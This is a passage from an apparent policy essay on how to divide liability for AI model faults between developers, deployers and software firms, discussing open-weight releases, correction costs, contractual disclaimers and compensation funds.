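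Because a developer cannot monitor, update or withdraw downloaded copies of an open-weight model, a law requiring any of this would effectively ban open weights. Brown suggests that policymakers consider how a company releases its model when they allocate responsibility. An open-weight developer can still test the model before release, publish its known faults, invite reports and correct the next version. Companies that host the model for others could take on the duties that depend on seeing how people use it.

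A correction is worth less when deployers don't have to install it. If the deployers that accounted for 40% of the harm switched to a corrected model, the £2 million repair would prevent £2.4 million of losses. If the figure were 30%, the repair would prevent only £1.8 million and cost more than it saved, even before counting the deployers' own costs. Deployers then have to bear more of the responsibility, because they decide which copy they run.

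If releasing a model's weights brings a lighter duty, a developer might release them to escape the heavier one. Leading developers are unlikely to do this with their best models, because they would be giving away what they sell. It is more plausible for an old model that has become expensive to monitor.

### Would deployers stop checking?

A bank that expects the developer to pay for mistakes may test its assistant less carefully, which is a good reason not to shift the whole loss to the developer. The bank could instead owe the customer full compensation and recover a share from the developer if the bank had run the recommended tests and reported the problem promptly. The customer would have one company to claim against, and the bank would still have a reason to test the assistant carefully.

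The developer could defeat this arrangement by using its standard terms to exclude the bank's claim. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023, which Brown describes, proposed a way to avoid the same problem with ordinary software. It would have stopped suppliers from disclaiming liability by contract, set a standard of care, and protected companies that took reasonable measures to secure their products. For an AI developer, those measures could include looking for harm.

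### Control, knowledge, profit and ability to pay

When the fault is in the model itself, nearly all the usual reasons for holding a company responsible apply to the developer. It controls the model, earns money from it, could discover the fault by testing, and can probably afford the repair. In other cases, these reasons apply to different companies.

Control is the best guide to who should repair a fault, because only a company that can fix it can prevent the next loss. Control is less helpful for deciding who should report it. A bank that notices version B's mistake cannot correct the model, so its duty should be to tell the developer. Knowledge alone is also a poor basis for responsibility, because companies can choose how much to find out.

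A company that profits from a fault might be tempted to leave it in place. The bank gains when its assistant steers people towards its own credit card, while the developer earns the same small fee whether the advice is good or bad. But knowing who profits doesn't help much in identifying who can prevent harm. A debt charity makes no profit, and its assistant could still give advice that makes people lose their right to pay by instalments.

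Ability to pay matters most to the person who has lost money. The jaw implant patients pursued DuPont after Vitek, the company that designed the implants, had gone bankrupt. If a small software firm ruined its customers and then went bankrupt, those customers would likewise pursue the model developer. Making the developer pay would compensate them, but it would do little to make the next software firm more careful. Compulsory insurance or a shared fund would be better. The US compensates people for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

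None of these principles settles the case of the assistant that the software firm told to keep replies short. The developer and the firm each controlled part of the cause, and neither knew about the other's part. A workable default would be for the bank to compensate the customer and the two suppliers to split the cost equally, unless one could show it had warned the other. The developer would then have a reason to tell software firms that the model needs to ask about other bills, and the software firm would have a reason to find out what the model needs before telling it to be brief.
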